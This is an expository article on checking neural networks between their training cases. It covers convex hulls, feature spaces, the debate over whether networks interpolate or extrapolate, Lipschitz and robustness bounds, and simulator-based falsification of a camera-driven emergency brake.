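# Checking a neural network between its training cases by interpolating in a semantic feature space

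## What it means to check a network between its training cases

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Developers set the weights by running the network on a finite collection of examples and correcting it wherever its output is wrong, then use it on inputs outside that collection. A tester can often work out what conventional software will do by reading its source code. Reading the code does not help with a network because its behaviour comes from data, as Riccio and Tonella (2022) note in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. Testers instead give the network inputs and examine its outputs. One family of tests concentrates on inputs that fall in the gaps in the training data, where they resemble several training examples at once but are identical to none of them.

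Suppose an emergency brake acts on the output of a neural network, which labels each picture from a windscreen camera "car" or "no car". The output was right on every picture the engineers tried, including one of a car 10 metres ahead in bright sun and one of a car 30 metres ahead at dusk. From those outputs alone, the engineers can't conclude anything about a car 20 metres ahead in late afternoon light, because two networks can give the same outputs on every picture they tried and different outputs on this one. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021), a survey of the mathematics of deep learning, explains that infinitely many functions fit a finite set of data equally well, and only some of them do well on new data.

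### Why a good average does not settle it

The usual evidence about new inputs is held-out accuracy. Developers keep back part of their labelled data, train on the rest, and count how often the network is right on the part they kept. That count estimates an average. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, write the corresponding error rate as

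λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

where I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies input x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x), the operational profile, is the probability density of meeting x in use. Every region of inputs counts in proportion to how often it occurs.

Rare regions therefore contribute little to λ. Suppose a car close ahead against a low sun appears in one picture in 200, and the network gets half of those pictures wrong and everything else right. Its accuracy is still 99.75 per cent. A held-out set of 1,000 pictures would contain about five such scenes, too few to show much even if someone examined them separately. To assess this region, the engineers want the same integral with the operational profile restricted to the region, and they cannot infer its value from a good value of λ.

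An error slice is a group of cases on which a network does systematically worse. *CB-SLICE* (2026), by Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, starts from the observation that a network can have such slices even when its average performance is strong. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) makes the definition precise by requiring the expected loss inside a slice to exceed the expected loss over the whole population by more than a chosen threshold. Methods for finding slices group mistakes the network has already made on held-out data, so they cannot find a slice in a region with no held-out cases. To learn about that region, somebody has to collect or build a new case.

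### Points, neighbours and hulls

Building a case "between" others requires a space in which "between" is meaningful. A *training case* is one input from the training data together with its correct output, such as a windscreen picture and the label "car". The *raw input space* has one coordinate for each number the network receives. A colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million of these numbers, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible pictures.

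A *semantic feature space* has far fewer coordinates than a picture has pixels, and each coordinate is ideally a meaningful property of the case. For an emergency brake of this sort, *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Seshia, Jha and Dreossi) uses three: the brightness of the picture, the sideways position of the other car and its distance ahead. A scene is then a short list, such as "brightness 0.8, centred, 10 metres". The check combines cases in this space because averaging the pixels of two photographs gives something like a double exposure, with two faint cars instead of one car halfway between them.

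To find neighbours, the tester needs a *distance*, a rule that gives one number for how different two points are. The most familiar rule, Euclidean distance, squares the difference in each feature, adds the squares and takes the root. Because this combines metres with units of brightness, someone has to decide how many metres a change in brightness is worth. Suppose a scene has a car 20 metres ahead and brightness 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. One training case has a car at 22 metres and brightness 0.1, and another has a car at 30 metres and brightness 0.5. The darker case is nearer if the full brightness scale is worth one metre, but the brighter case is nearer if it is worth 100 metres. The *k nearest neighbours* are the k training cases closest to a given point under the chosen distance, so with k = 1 the neighbour in this example depends on the scaling.

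A *convex combination* is a weighted average whose weights are not negative and sum to one. For example, cars at 10 and 30 metres, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, combine to a car at 25 metres. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the set of all their convex combinations. If each training scene is a dot on a plot of distance against brightness, a rubber band stretched around the dots encloses the hull. A new scene lies inside the hull if some convex combination of the training scenes reproduces it exactly. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, set up this test as a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

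Barbiero and colleagues warn that a point inside the hull can still be where training cases are sparse, and that a model may do better on a point just outside the hull but close to a known case. With training scenes at 5 and 100 metres and none in between, a car at 50 metres is inside the hull but 45 metres from the nearest training scene, while a car at 102 metres is outside it but only 2 metres from one. This is the reason for combining only near neighbours and considering how near they are.

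Machine learning uses the word "interpolation" in two ways, one about where a sample lies and the other about how closely a model fits its training data. Checking a network between its training cases concerns only the sample's position. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines a new sample as a case of interpolation if it belongs to the convex hull of the existing samples, and of extrapolation if it does not. The paper distinguishes this from the "interpolation regime", in which a model has zero error on its training data. Belkin uses the word in this second sense, for a model that fits its data exactly, including the noise. A network that outputs the right label for every training picture interpolates in Belkin's sense, regardless of what it outputs for the pictures in between.

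### The check in five steps

1. Describe each training case by its features. Case i becomes a point fᵢ in the feature space: for a driving scene, its brightness and the position of the other car.
2. Choose neighbours. The tester picks a place to check, perhaps a gap in the data, and finds the k training cases nearest to it.
3. Combine their features. With weights w₁ to wₖ that are not negative and sum to one, the new point is z = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ.
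4. Turn z into an input. A program or a second network produces a picture that has these features. This is the *interpolated case*.
5. Run the network on the interpolated case and compare its output with a reference answer. A difference between the two is a *discrepancy*.

Published methods share this outline but differ in the middle steps. Seshia and colleagues spread their test points systematically over the feature space instead of mixing neighbours, then turn each point into an image and run the network on it. LATTE, a tool presented in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026), starts from one known image and moves it a fixed fraction of the way toward an image of another class.

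Interpolated cases test whether a network generalises, whereas the better-known adversarial attack alters an input very slightly, often invisibly, until the network gets it wrong. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) distinguishes robustness testing, which changes an input but preserves its meaning, from generalisation testing, which looks for inputs that are both new and valid. Interpolation is generalisation testing because it produces new situations. A car at 25 metres is a different scene from a car at 10 metres, and the right braking force may be different too.

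### Where the features come from

Step four decides which feature spaces are usable, since it requires a way back from features to an input.

Simulator parameters offer the most direct semantic feature space. The features are the settings of a *renderer*, a program that draws scenes. If the tester sets the distance to 25 metres, the renderer draws the car 25 metres away. Each coordinate has a plain meaning, and the tester knows what the picture contains because they chose the settings. However, someone must first build a good model of the domain, and Merabishvili and colleagues note that the model's fidelity limits how good the tests can be. The approach also works outside driving. Riccio and Tonella describe a tool that represents a handwritten digit by the control points of its strokes, shifts the points and converts the result back to pixels.

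If nobody has written such a program, a generative model can learn a feature space from examples. In a variational autoencoder, a common design, one network (the *encoder*) compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and another (the *decoder*) reconstructs the picture from the list. Developers train the two together so that the reconstruction is close to the original. The space of these lists is called a *latent space*. It can capture things that no simulator author thought of, but its coordinates need not correspond to anything people can name. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) acknowledges that a generator's latent space cannot be perfectly disentangled. For example, a tester who turns up the brightness of a driving scene might also change the car's shape. A decoder trained on too few night scenes will draw them poorly.

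An *embedding* is the list of numbers a trained model uses to represent an input, typically taken from one of its inner layers. Embeddings are good for measuring similarity, and several of the slice-finding methods that Konforti and colleagues review use them to group existing cases. Two embeddings are easy to average, but often no decoder exists to turn the average into a picture, and then the check stops after step three. The tester can look up which recorded scenes lie near the average but cannot run the network on a scene that has exactly that embedding.

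### What counts as a wrong answer

Unlike a training case, an interpolated case doesn't come with a correct output, so the tester needs an *oracle*, a rule that says which outputs count as wrong. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of software testing methods, describes the general oracle problem for machine-learning systems, where the expected output may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain.

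The reference that takes the least work to obtain comes from the neighbours. If the output is a number, such as a braking force, the tester combines the neighbours' correct outputs with the same weights as their features. If it is a label and all the neighbours share it, the interpolated case should have it too. Both rules assume that the correct answer changes smoothly, or not at all, over the distance involved. Dong and colleagues state a condition that would justify the rule for labels: if any two inputs with different correct labels lie at least 2r apart, everything within r of a training case must share its label. They base this condition on observations of image datasets with distance measured in pixels, so a tester who works with brightness and metres has to justify it separately. When the correct output is to brake for one neighbour and not for another, it changes somewhere between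 them, and the tester can't tell where from the neighbours alone. The rule for numbers can also fail when the correct answer changes smoothly but not linearly. A car needs roughly four times the distance to stop from twice the speed, so the average of the stopping distances at 10 and 20 metres per second is too long for 15, and a network that output the correct distance would show a discrepancy.

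Using neighbours in this way is related to metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998. Metamorphic testing checks a relation between several outputs without requiring the right value of any of them. For example, mirroring a road scene left to right should change the sign of the steering command. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) stresses that this saves work, because the tester defines the relation once and can apply it to any number of generated cases without labelling them.

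The reference can be the neighbours' correct output or the network's own output on them, and the choice matters. One of the two oracles that Duan and colleagues use is the network's prediction on the original image, and they treat a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not as a proven error. An unchanged prediction doesn't prove that the network is correct, either. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input is perfectly stable but useless. A brake network that always output "no car" would also pass a stability test.

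The other oracle in LATTE uses a second model as the reference. The tester runs two networks on the same input and records where their outputs differ. This works when no correct label is available, but it does not show which network is wrong, and two networks trained on the same data may well make the same mistake.

Where a specification exists, such as a law of physics or a written requirement, it avoids both problems. For example, Seshia and colleagues require a car to stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle throughout a drive. The rule applies to the whole vehicle, not just the network, so failing to detect a car far down the road need not violate it, but the same failure at close range could.

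The remaining oracle is human judgement, which is slow and costly, and every other oracle relies on it at some point. A network accepts any input of the right format, so an animal classifier shown a photograph of a car will output an animal. Riccio and Tonella therefore call a test input valid only if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the permitted labels. Such a person can also catch *semantic drift*, a change in meaning between the original case and the test case made from it. For example, if a decoder has blurred a car into the road surface, the output "no car" may describe the picture correctly, and the decoder has caused the mismatch with the original label.

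## Image datasets: why the one-dimensional picture fails for raw pixels

With a single feature, checking between training cases works well. Suppose the feature is the distance to the car ahead, and someone draws N training cases and one new case independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the N + 1 distances has the same chance of being the smallest, so the new one is the smallest with probability 1/(N + 1), and it is the largest with the same probability. It therefore lies between the smallest and the largest training case with probability

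1 − 2/(N + 1) = (N − 1)/(N + 1)

On a line, the convex hull of the training cases is the interval from the smallest case to the largest. A new case falls inside it 98 per cent of the time for N = 100 training cases and 99.8 per cent of the time for N = 1,000.

Two close neighbours also narrow down the correct answer, provided that it changes smoothly. Suppose a straight line joins the correct outputs at two training cases a and b, a distance h apart, and the second derivative of the true function f is at most M in absolute value. At a point x between them, the line differs from the true value by ½ |f″(ξ)| (x − a)(b − x) for some ξ between a and b. The product (x − a)(b − x) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4, so the error is at most M h²/8. For example, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared from speed v stops in v²/16 metres, which gives M = 1/8. With known cases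 at 10 and 20 metres per second, the line is at most 1.56 metres off. Adding a case at 15 metres per second reduces this maximum to 0.39 metres.

That bound holds for a straight line, but a network may not follow one between the same two cases. Its error can instead be bounded using the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest change in a function's output per unit of change in its input. Let this be L for the true function and K for the network, and suppose the network is right at both cases, which are h apart. Any point between them is within h/2 of one of them, so the true value differs from the value at that case by at most Lh/2, and the network's output differs from it by at most Kh/2. The error is therefore at most (L + K)h/2. The tester may know L from physics, but a perfect fit to the training data puts no upper limit on K.

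Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2024), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, show that interpolating between noisy samples can produce large errors even with one input. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive values unchanged, so the graph of such a network consists of straight pieces. Among all the networks with one hidden layer that fit a set of noisy samples exactly, they studied the one with the smallest weights. When two samples lie very close together but have different noisy labels, the piece joining them is very steep, and the network often extends it past a sample, creating a spike. As the number of randomly placed samples grows, the mean squared error goes to infinity, while the mean absolute error stays within a constant factor of the noise, because the spikes are tall but narrow. With evenly spaced samples, the mean squared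 error also stays bounded.

No samples constrain the network outside the interval. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) shows this with ReLU networks fitted to x² between −3 and 3. Additional samples improve the positions of the joints between the network's straight pieces, but beyond the last sample the outermost piece continues in a straight line while x² curves away from it.

With one feature, a new case is nearly always inside the hull of the training cases and close to one of them, and the check works if both the network and the true function are smooth between samples. Images represented as raw pixels lack each of these advantages, for different reasons.

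### New pictures fall outside the hull

A point is outside the convex hull if there is any direction in which it is more extreme than every training case. A line has only two directions, far fewer than a space with thousands of coordinates. With 100 training cases and independent features, the chance that a new case is within the observed range on every feature is about 98 per cent for one feature, 82 per cent for 10 and 14 per cent for 100. A case must be in range on every feature to be in the hull, but that is far from enough. In 100 dimensions, 100 points lie in a flat slice of at most 99 dimensions, so a new point lands in their hull with probability zero.

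Balestriero and colleagues build on a 1988 theorem by the mathematicians Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi. It assumes that the training cases and the new case come independently and uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. If the number of training cases N stays below about

2^(d/2) / d

the probability that the new case is in the hull tends to zero as d grows. The threshold is about 11 trillion cases for d = 100. For the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, it has 459 digits. These values are only indicative because the theorem describes a limit, and photographs do not fill a ball evenly: neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, which leaves fewer directions in which pictures really differ.

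Balestriero and colleagues therefore also counted how many test pictures lay in the hull of the training pictures for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour pictures of animals and vehicles) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). They varied the number of pixels, either by taking larger and larger patches from the centre of each picture or by shrinking the whole picture. The share inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of pixels grew. It was negligible well before the full picture, though their largest patches had only 147 numbers, less than 1 per cent of an ImageNet picture.

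Hull membership can also be tested on the features a network extracts from pixels, which are arguably what the network works on. In one experiment, ResNet18, a standard image network, represented each picture by 512 numbers, of which 10, 20 or 30 were selected at random. With a version trained on ImageNet, 90 per cent of the ImageNet test pictures were in the hull for 10 features, 26 per cent for 20 and 1 per cent for 30. Using all 512 could not raise the share, because a weighted average that reproduces a point still does so when some coordinates are dropped. A network with random, untrained weights gave almost the same figures: 91, 30 and 3 per cent. Hull membership in this experiment evidently depended much more on the number of features than on their quality.

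A test picture can lie outside the convex hull of the training set and still be close to it. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) found that every test picture in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the hull in pixel space. The farthest CIFAR-10 test picture was about 3,500 units from the hull, while two training pictures were 4,838 units apart on average and 13,621 at most. Randomly shuffling all the pixel values made the distances to the hull orders of magnitude larger. Yousefzadeh concludes that classifying these pictures takes "moderate" extrapolation.

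A tester will not see any of this in a plot. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to draw all the corners of an eight-dimensional cube in two dimensions. Each corner of the cube is outside the hull of the others, but in the drawings many appeared to be surrounded by other corners.

### Averages of pictures that no camera would take

Even a point inside the hull may be useless as a test. If we average the pixels of two road pictures, one with a car on the left and one with a car on the right, we get a double exposure with two transparent cars instead of one car in the middle.

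A single row of nine pixels shows why interpolating between raw images fails. Suppose the road has brightness 1 and the car, one pixel wide, has brightness 0. One picture has the car at pixel 2 and the other has it at pixel 8. Their average has brightness 0.5 at pixels 2 and 8, and brightness 1 at pixel 5, where the car should be. Changing the weights darkens one of the two gray pixels and lightens the other, but never puts a car at pixel 5. If a brake network gives a strange output on this picture, the tester has learned nothing about cars in the middle of the road, and it is hard to say what the right output would have been.

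Averaging pixels does work for some features, such as brightness. If dimming multiplies all pixels by the same factor, the average of a bright and a dim copy of one picture is a real picture of intermediate brightness. This is because the average of two pictures lies on the straight line between them in pixel space, and changing the brightness moves a picture along such a line. Changing position moves the picture along a curve instead.

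*Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) takes a network that classifies CIFAR-10 test photographs with more than 90 per cent accuracy and moves each photograph to the nearest point, in pixel space, of the convex hull of the training set. Accuracy on the moved pictures is 33 per cent. Each nearest point is a weighted average of training pictures. For the first test picture, a cat, the four with the largest weights are a cat, a car, a deer and a dog. Over the whole test set, only 27 per cent of the contributing pictures have the same label as the test picture. The move visibly alters the object, so semantic drift may account for some of the lost accuracy, and the original label is a poor standard for judging the network's answer at the new point.

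Yousefzadeh then repeated the exercise with the 64 numbers in the network's last hidden layer. Moving the test cases to the hull in that space left accuracy unchanged, and 78 per cent of the contributing pictures had the right label. This is a large improvement, but the test is an easy one because training had arranged these 64 numbers so that a simple linear rule could classify them. A point that this rule classifies correctly may not correspond to a plausible photograph, and finding a picture for each point required solving a separate optimisation problem.

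### One parameter, many pixels

One objection to the hull experiments is that real pictures have far fewer degrees of freedom than they have pixels. For example, if a car slides from left to right across a fixed road, the pictures of it form a family described by one number, the car's position. Such a family is a *manifold*, a low-dimensional and possibly curved surface inside a larger space. The *manifold hypothesis* holds that natural data lie close to a manifold. If the family has one dimension, the formula (N − 1)/(N + 1) might apply again.

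Balestriero and colleagues simulated three kinds of data: points spread over all d dimensions, points on a bent curve with one parameter, and points spread over a flat four-dimensional slice of a larger space. They measured how many samples were needed to keep a constant chance that a new point would land in the samples' convex hull. As the surrounding space grew, this number stayed the same for the flat slice but kept rising for the curve (exponentially, on their reading of the simulations), even though a single parameter generated all the curve's data. They conclude that the number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data.

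The row of nine pixels shows how varying one parameter can produce pictures that span many dimensions. Placing the car at each pixel in turn gives nine pictures. Pixel 5 is dark when the car is there but bright in the other eight pictures, so it is bright in every weighted average of those eight. The picture with the car at pixel 5 is therefore outside the convex hull of the others, even though pixel 5 is in the middle of the row. Each of the nine pictures is outside the hull of the other eight for the same reason, and the smallest flat space that contains them all has eight dimensions. With more pixels, the car has more distinguishable positions, and each one adds a dimension.

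If the tester uses the position itself as the coordinate, the curve becomes a straight line. The nine pictures become the numbers 1 to 9, the cars at 4 and 6 average to a car at 5, and the one-dimensional formula holds again if the positions are drawn at random. However, the tester must know the parameter's value for every case and have a way to turn a value back into a picture, such as a simulator or a decoder.

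The choice of coordinates can matter even for plain numbers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network to copy its input, using only even numbers. The network copied nearby even numbers correctly but gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 is between 6 and 8. But if the network receives its input as binary digits, the last digit is 0 in every training case and 1 in every odd number, so all odd numbers lie outside the hull.

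### Near neighbours run out

Good features do not help if there are too many of them, because having a training case near every possible case means covering the whole range of each feature in combination with all the others. With ten values per feature, three features take 1,000 cases, six take a million and ten take 10 billion. The emergency brake has three features (brightness, sideways position and distance), so the number of cases is manageable. Adding the weather, the bend of the road, the speed of both cars and the colour of the other car would bring the total to eight features and 100 million cases, which is much harder to cover.

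The same calculation gives the typical distance to a neighbour. Suppose N cases are spread evenly over a space of d features, each running from 0 to 1. A box that contains one case on average has sides of length 1/N^(1/d). With a million cases and three features, this length is 0.01, so a neighbour differs by about 1 per cent of the range on each feature. With ten features it is 0.25, and with 100 it is 0.87, so a neighbour may be at the other end of the range on most features. The error bounds from the one-dimensional case grow with this distance, so they soon allow errors as large as the outputs.

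This problem affects any feature space, including one built by experts. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a paper on models that predict how atoms behave, notes that the number of points needed to approximate a convex hull grows exponentially with the dimension of the feature space. A rule that accepts only points inside the hull then rejects most of the space as unfamiliar.

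A tester can respond by keeping only a few features, but the omitted ones still vary. If the description leaves out the weather, a dry road and an icy road at the same distance and brightness become the same point, and no single braking force is right for both. The exponential count is also a worst case in one respect, because it treats all features as equally important. *Into the danger zone* (2026), a mathematical study of when models can extrapolate stably, considers functions that become smoother from one coordinate to the next, and calls the effect of this growing smoothness a "blessing of high dimensionality". The tester would have to establish whether a particular driving or image task has this structure.

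### A perfect fit can be steep

Even when a new case is real, inside the hull and reasonably close to a training case, the network can be wrong if its output changes sharply between the two. There is a reason to expect such sharp changes in high dimension.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training cases with d coordinates each and a network with p adjustable weights. They prove that if the network fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must, with high probability, be at least about

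√(nd / p)

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how far below the noise level the fit goes. Roughly n weights are enough to fit n labels, but the bound is then √d, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Keeping it constant takes about nd weights, d times as many.

The argument is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips of +1 and −1. It starts with one function, with Lipschitz constant L, fixed before seeing the data. In high dimension d, a function that is nowhere steep has almost the same value nearly everywhere, a property known as isoperimetry. So of the region where the function is near +1 and the region where it is near −1, at least one has probability below about exp(−d/L²). The chance that the function fits all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights of limited size can represent roughly exp(p) functions that differ noticeably, so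 the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

The result assumes that the labels contain noise, that the weights are not extremely large, and that the inputs have the isoperimetry property. This property holds for normally distributed data and some curved manifolds, but nobody has established it for photographs. In a comparison they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke guess that MNIST has an effective dimension between 15 and 150. With 60,000 training pictures, a smooth fit should then need between 1 and 10 million weights. In experiments with networks trained to resist small alterations, accuracy on altered digits jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent near 200,000 weights and reached about 95 per cent near 3 million. The prediction is too high, but it is much closer than the roughly 10,000 weights expected under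 the classical rule of one weight per equation.

The theorem has two limits for a tester. It concerns only the steepest slope anywhere, and Bubeck and Sellke note that the average slope can be extremely small at the same time, so the theorem doesn't show where the steep places are or how many real cases fall there. It also gives only a minimum for the steepest slope. A network with more than nd weights can be smooth, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A tester can only check a particular gap in the data by examining the network there.

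### Interpolation or extrapolation?

Balestriero and colleagues conclude from their experiments that networks must be extrapolating, since they do well on test pictures that are almost all outside the hull, and that hull membership is a poor indicator of how well a network generalises. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts that almost all the test pictures are outside the hull but disputes that the networks must be extrapolating.

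Bonnasse-Gahot trained several networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. An autoencoder then compressed the activations of those units to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstructed them. He fed the reconstructed activations into the rest of the network and measured its accuracy. Four or eight numbers were enough to match the original network's accuracy. In the compressed spaces with up to eight coordinates, almost all the test pictures lay in the hull of the training pictures.

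In two dimensions, test points would fall inside the convex hull of the training points with almost any data, because tens of thousands of training points leave little room outside it. The result matters because the networks remain accurate after the compression. They apparently use only a handful of degrees of freedom at that layer, and they interpolate with respect to those.

Yousefzadeh, by contrast, found all CIFAR-10 test pictures outside the hull in 64 learned features. The two findings look contradictory, but if the published figures for CIFAR-10 are arranged by the number of coordinates, they fall roughly into line:

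| Coordinates | Number | Test pictures in the hull | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed by an autoencoder | 2 to 8 | almost all | Bonnasse-Gahot |
| Randomly selected ResNet18 features | 10 | 92% | Balestriero and colleagues |
| Compressed by an autoencoder | 16 | about half | Bonnasse-Gahot |
| Randomly selected ResNet18 features | 20 | 21% | Balestriero and colleagues |
| Randomly selected ResNet18 features | 30 | 0% | Balestriero and colleagues |
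| All features of a last hidden layer | 64 | none | Yousefzadeh |

The networks differ, so the table is not a controlled comparison. Still, much of the disagreement is about which coordinates deserve to be counted.

Whether a point falls inside the hull of the training cases depends on the shape of the feature space as well as its number of dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot gives the example of two units that respond to a single quantity, each most strongly at a different value and less on either side. As the quantity moves between its values in two training cases, the pair of responses traces an arc. Every case along the way has a value between those two, but none lies on the straight line that joins the training cases' responses. Stretching or rotating a space keeps straight lines straight and so preserves hull membership. An autoencoder can also unbend the space, which can bring an outside point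 inside the hull. Yousefzadeh's 64 features and the ResNet18 features are still in the bent form.

Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether hull membership predicts a correct answer, using the compressed space with 16 coordinates because it was the only one where the test set split about evenly between cases inside and outside the hull. In a statistical model that included both hull membership and distance to the nearest training case, distance was the main predictor, and the network was right more often on closer cases. This pattern was less clear for the simplest networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly anyway. The contribution of hull membership varied between datasets and networks. Balestriero and colleagues also reject the hull as a guide to performance, so the two sides largely agree on this point. The result also supports the warning by Barbiero and colleagues against relying on the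 hull alone.

Work from 2026 has mostly tried to reconcile the two positions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* judges that both are "probably right", because most predictions are close to interpolation along the manifold but are extrapolation with respect to the convex hull. It adds that networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond the manifold. *Into the danger zone* is more optimistic about some scientific problems, where trained networks often generalise much further from their training data than pessimistic guarantees imply. Its own guarantees depend on how smooth the target function is, which also mattered with one feature.

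*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) examines in which space a network interpolates. It extends a formula that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published in 2020. The formula expresses a trained network's output on a new input as its output before training plus a weighted sum of corrections from the training cases. A training case gets a large weight if small changes to the network's parameters affect the network's outputs on that case and on the new input in the same way. This measure of nearness depends on the network and can differ from nearness between the inputs themselves.

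In one of the paper's experiments, one class of points lies on a circle and the other fills a slightly smaller disc inside it. The 100 training points nearest to a given point by ordinary distance come from both classes. The 100 nearest by the network's own measure increasingly share one class as training proceeds. Another network learned a square wave, a function that jumps between two values at regular intervals. Two inputs on either side of a jump can be almost equal as numbers but far apart by the network's measure. The theory assumes smoother units than ReLU and the experiments are small, but they expose a problem with selecting neighbours by metres and brightness, because the training cases that most influence the network's output at a point may not be the ones the tester has averaged.

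## Driving simulators: describing similar scenes by their parameters

A simulator can turn any combination of metres and brightness into a picture, though these measurements may not match a network's own measure of nearness. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used this to look for failures in a simulated emergency brake. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) describes the experiment in detail. Seshia and colleagues built on it in 2018 to argue for what they call semantic adversarial deep learning. Unlike an ordinary adversarial attack, this approach looks for changes to the scene that could happen on a real road, and prioritises those that make the whole vehicle fail.

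### One road and three parameters

Dreossi and colleagues tested whether two standard image networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3, could tell if a camera picture contained a car. Both had been trained on the ImageNet photographs. Every test picture showed one car on the same two-lane desert road. Three features (the car's sideways position, its distance and the picture's brightness) each ran from 0 to 1, and a program drew the picture for any combination of values. For example, (0, 0, 0) stood for a dark picture with a near car on the left, and (1, 1, 1) for a bright picture with a distant car on the right. The published values imply that a distance of 1 meant 200 metres.

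Random points tend to leave clumps and gaps, so the researchers used two sequences that fill the cube more evenly. The Halton sequence takes the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on in binary, reverses their digits and puts them after the point. This gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, and each new value falls into a gap between earlier ones. Every further feature uses the same procedure with a different prime number as its base. In a lattice sequence, the i-th of m points is

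(i/m, {iα₁}, {iα₂})

where α₁ and α₂ are irrational numbers and the braces stand for the fractional part. Points are evenly spread if every box inside the cube contains a share of them close to the box's volume. Mathematicians call the largest deviation the "discrepancy" of the points, which has nothing to do with discrepancies between a network's output and a reference answer.

The researchers drew pictures for 1,000 lattice points and ran both networks on them. AlexNet tended to detect cars in either lane but miss cars in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training pictures included too few cars there. Inception-v3 missed fewer cars, but it failed on one scene while getting the neighbouring scenes right, so someone who had tested only those neighbours would have expected it to get that scene right too.

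Dreossi and colleagues also measured how well nearby outputs predict a network's behaviour. They interpolated linearly between the outputs on the 1,000 sampled scenes and compared the result with the network's actual output on 300 randomly chosen scenes. The two disagreed on 26 scenes for AlexNet and 52 for Inception-v3. Inception-v3, the better detector, was harder to predict from nearby cases, at least with this number of samples.

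These scenes lie between other tested scenes rather than between training cases, because both networks had learned from photographs and not from drawings of this road.

### From a missed car to a collision

The simulated braking system used radar to measure the distance to any obstacle within 30 metres. Beyond that, it relied on the network to detect cars, and a detection put it into a warning mode.

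Seshia and colleagues write their safety rule, a gap of at least 2 metres, as

G₀,ₜ (‖x_ego − x_obs‖ ≥ 2)

in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time. The G means "at every moment", from the start of the drive to its end at time t. The positions of the vehicle and the obstacle are x_ego and x_obs. The 2017 experiment used the weaker rule that the gap must never reach zero. The simulation gives each drive a score, which for this rule amounts to the smallest gap during the drive. A negative score means a collision.

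In the experiment, the other car stood still up to 60 metres ahead, and the tested vehicle started at up to 40 miles per hour. Trying every picture at every speed and distance would have taken too long, so the researchers divided the search:

1. They replaced the network with an imaginary one that is always right, and found the starting speeds and distances from which the vehicle avoids a collision.
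2. They repeated this with an imaginary network that is always wrong.
3. They took the starts that are safe with the perfect network but not with the useless one. Only in this *region of uncertainty* can the network's mistakes cause a crash.
4. They used pictures of cars at these distances to find scenes that the real network gets wrong.
5. They simulated the whole drive with the real network and these scenes. If a scene turns out to be harmless, the search updates the region and looks for another.

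The first three steps vary only speed and distance, so they need no pictures at all. The region they leave is much smaller than the original space. The researchers then found the following results with AlexNet, all at brightness 0.2:

| Starting speed (mph) | Distance (m) | Sideways position of the other car | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.5 (middle) | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | 0.5 (middle) | −23.86 |
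| 27 | 45 | 1.0 (right) | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | 0.5 (middle) | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | 0.0 (left) | 12.41 |

Moving the other car sideways turned a collision into a safe stop, because AlexNet detected it in the lanes but not in the middle. Other mistakes were harmless. For example, starting at 28 miles per hour from 50 metres away, the vehicle kept a gap of 9.93 metres although the network had missed the car. Inception-v3's isolated failure was also harmless, because the car in that picture was 4.88 metres away, where the brake used radar and the network's output could not affect the result.

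A misclassification therefore affects the vehicle's safety only if it changes the vehicle's behavior enough to break the rule. Seshia and colleagues see a practical benefit in this, especially for small devices with little computing power, because engineers can concentrate on the mistakes that lead to system failures and need not make the network robust to every altered picture. However, a mistake that is harmless with one braking system may be dangerous with another, so the tester has to repeat the search if the manufacturer later removes the radar or changes the speed at which the system operates.

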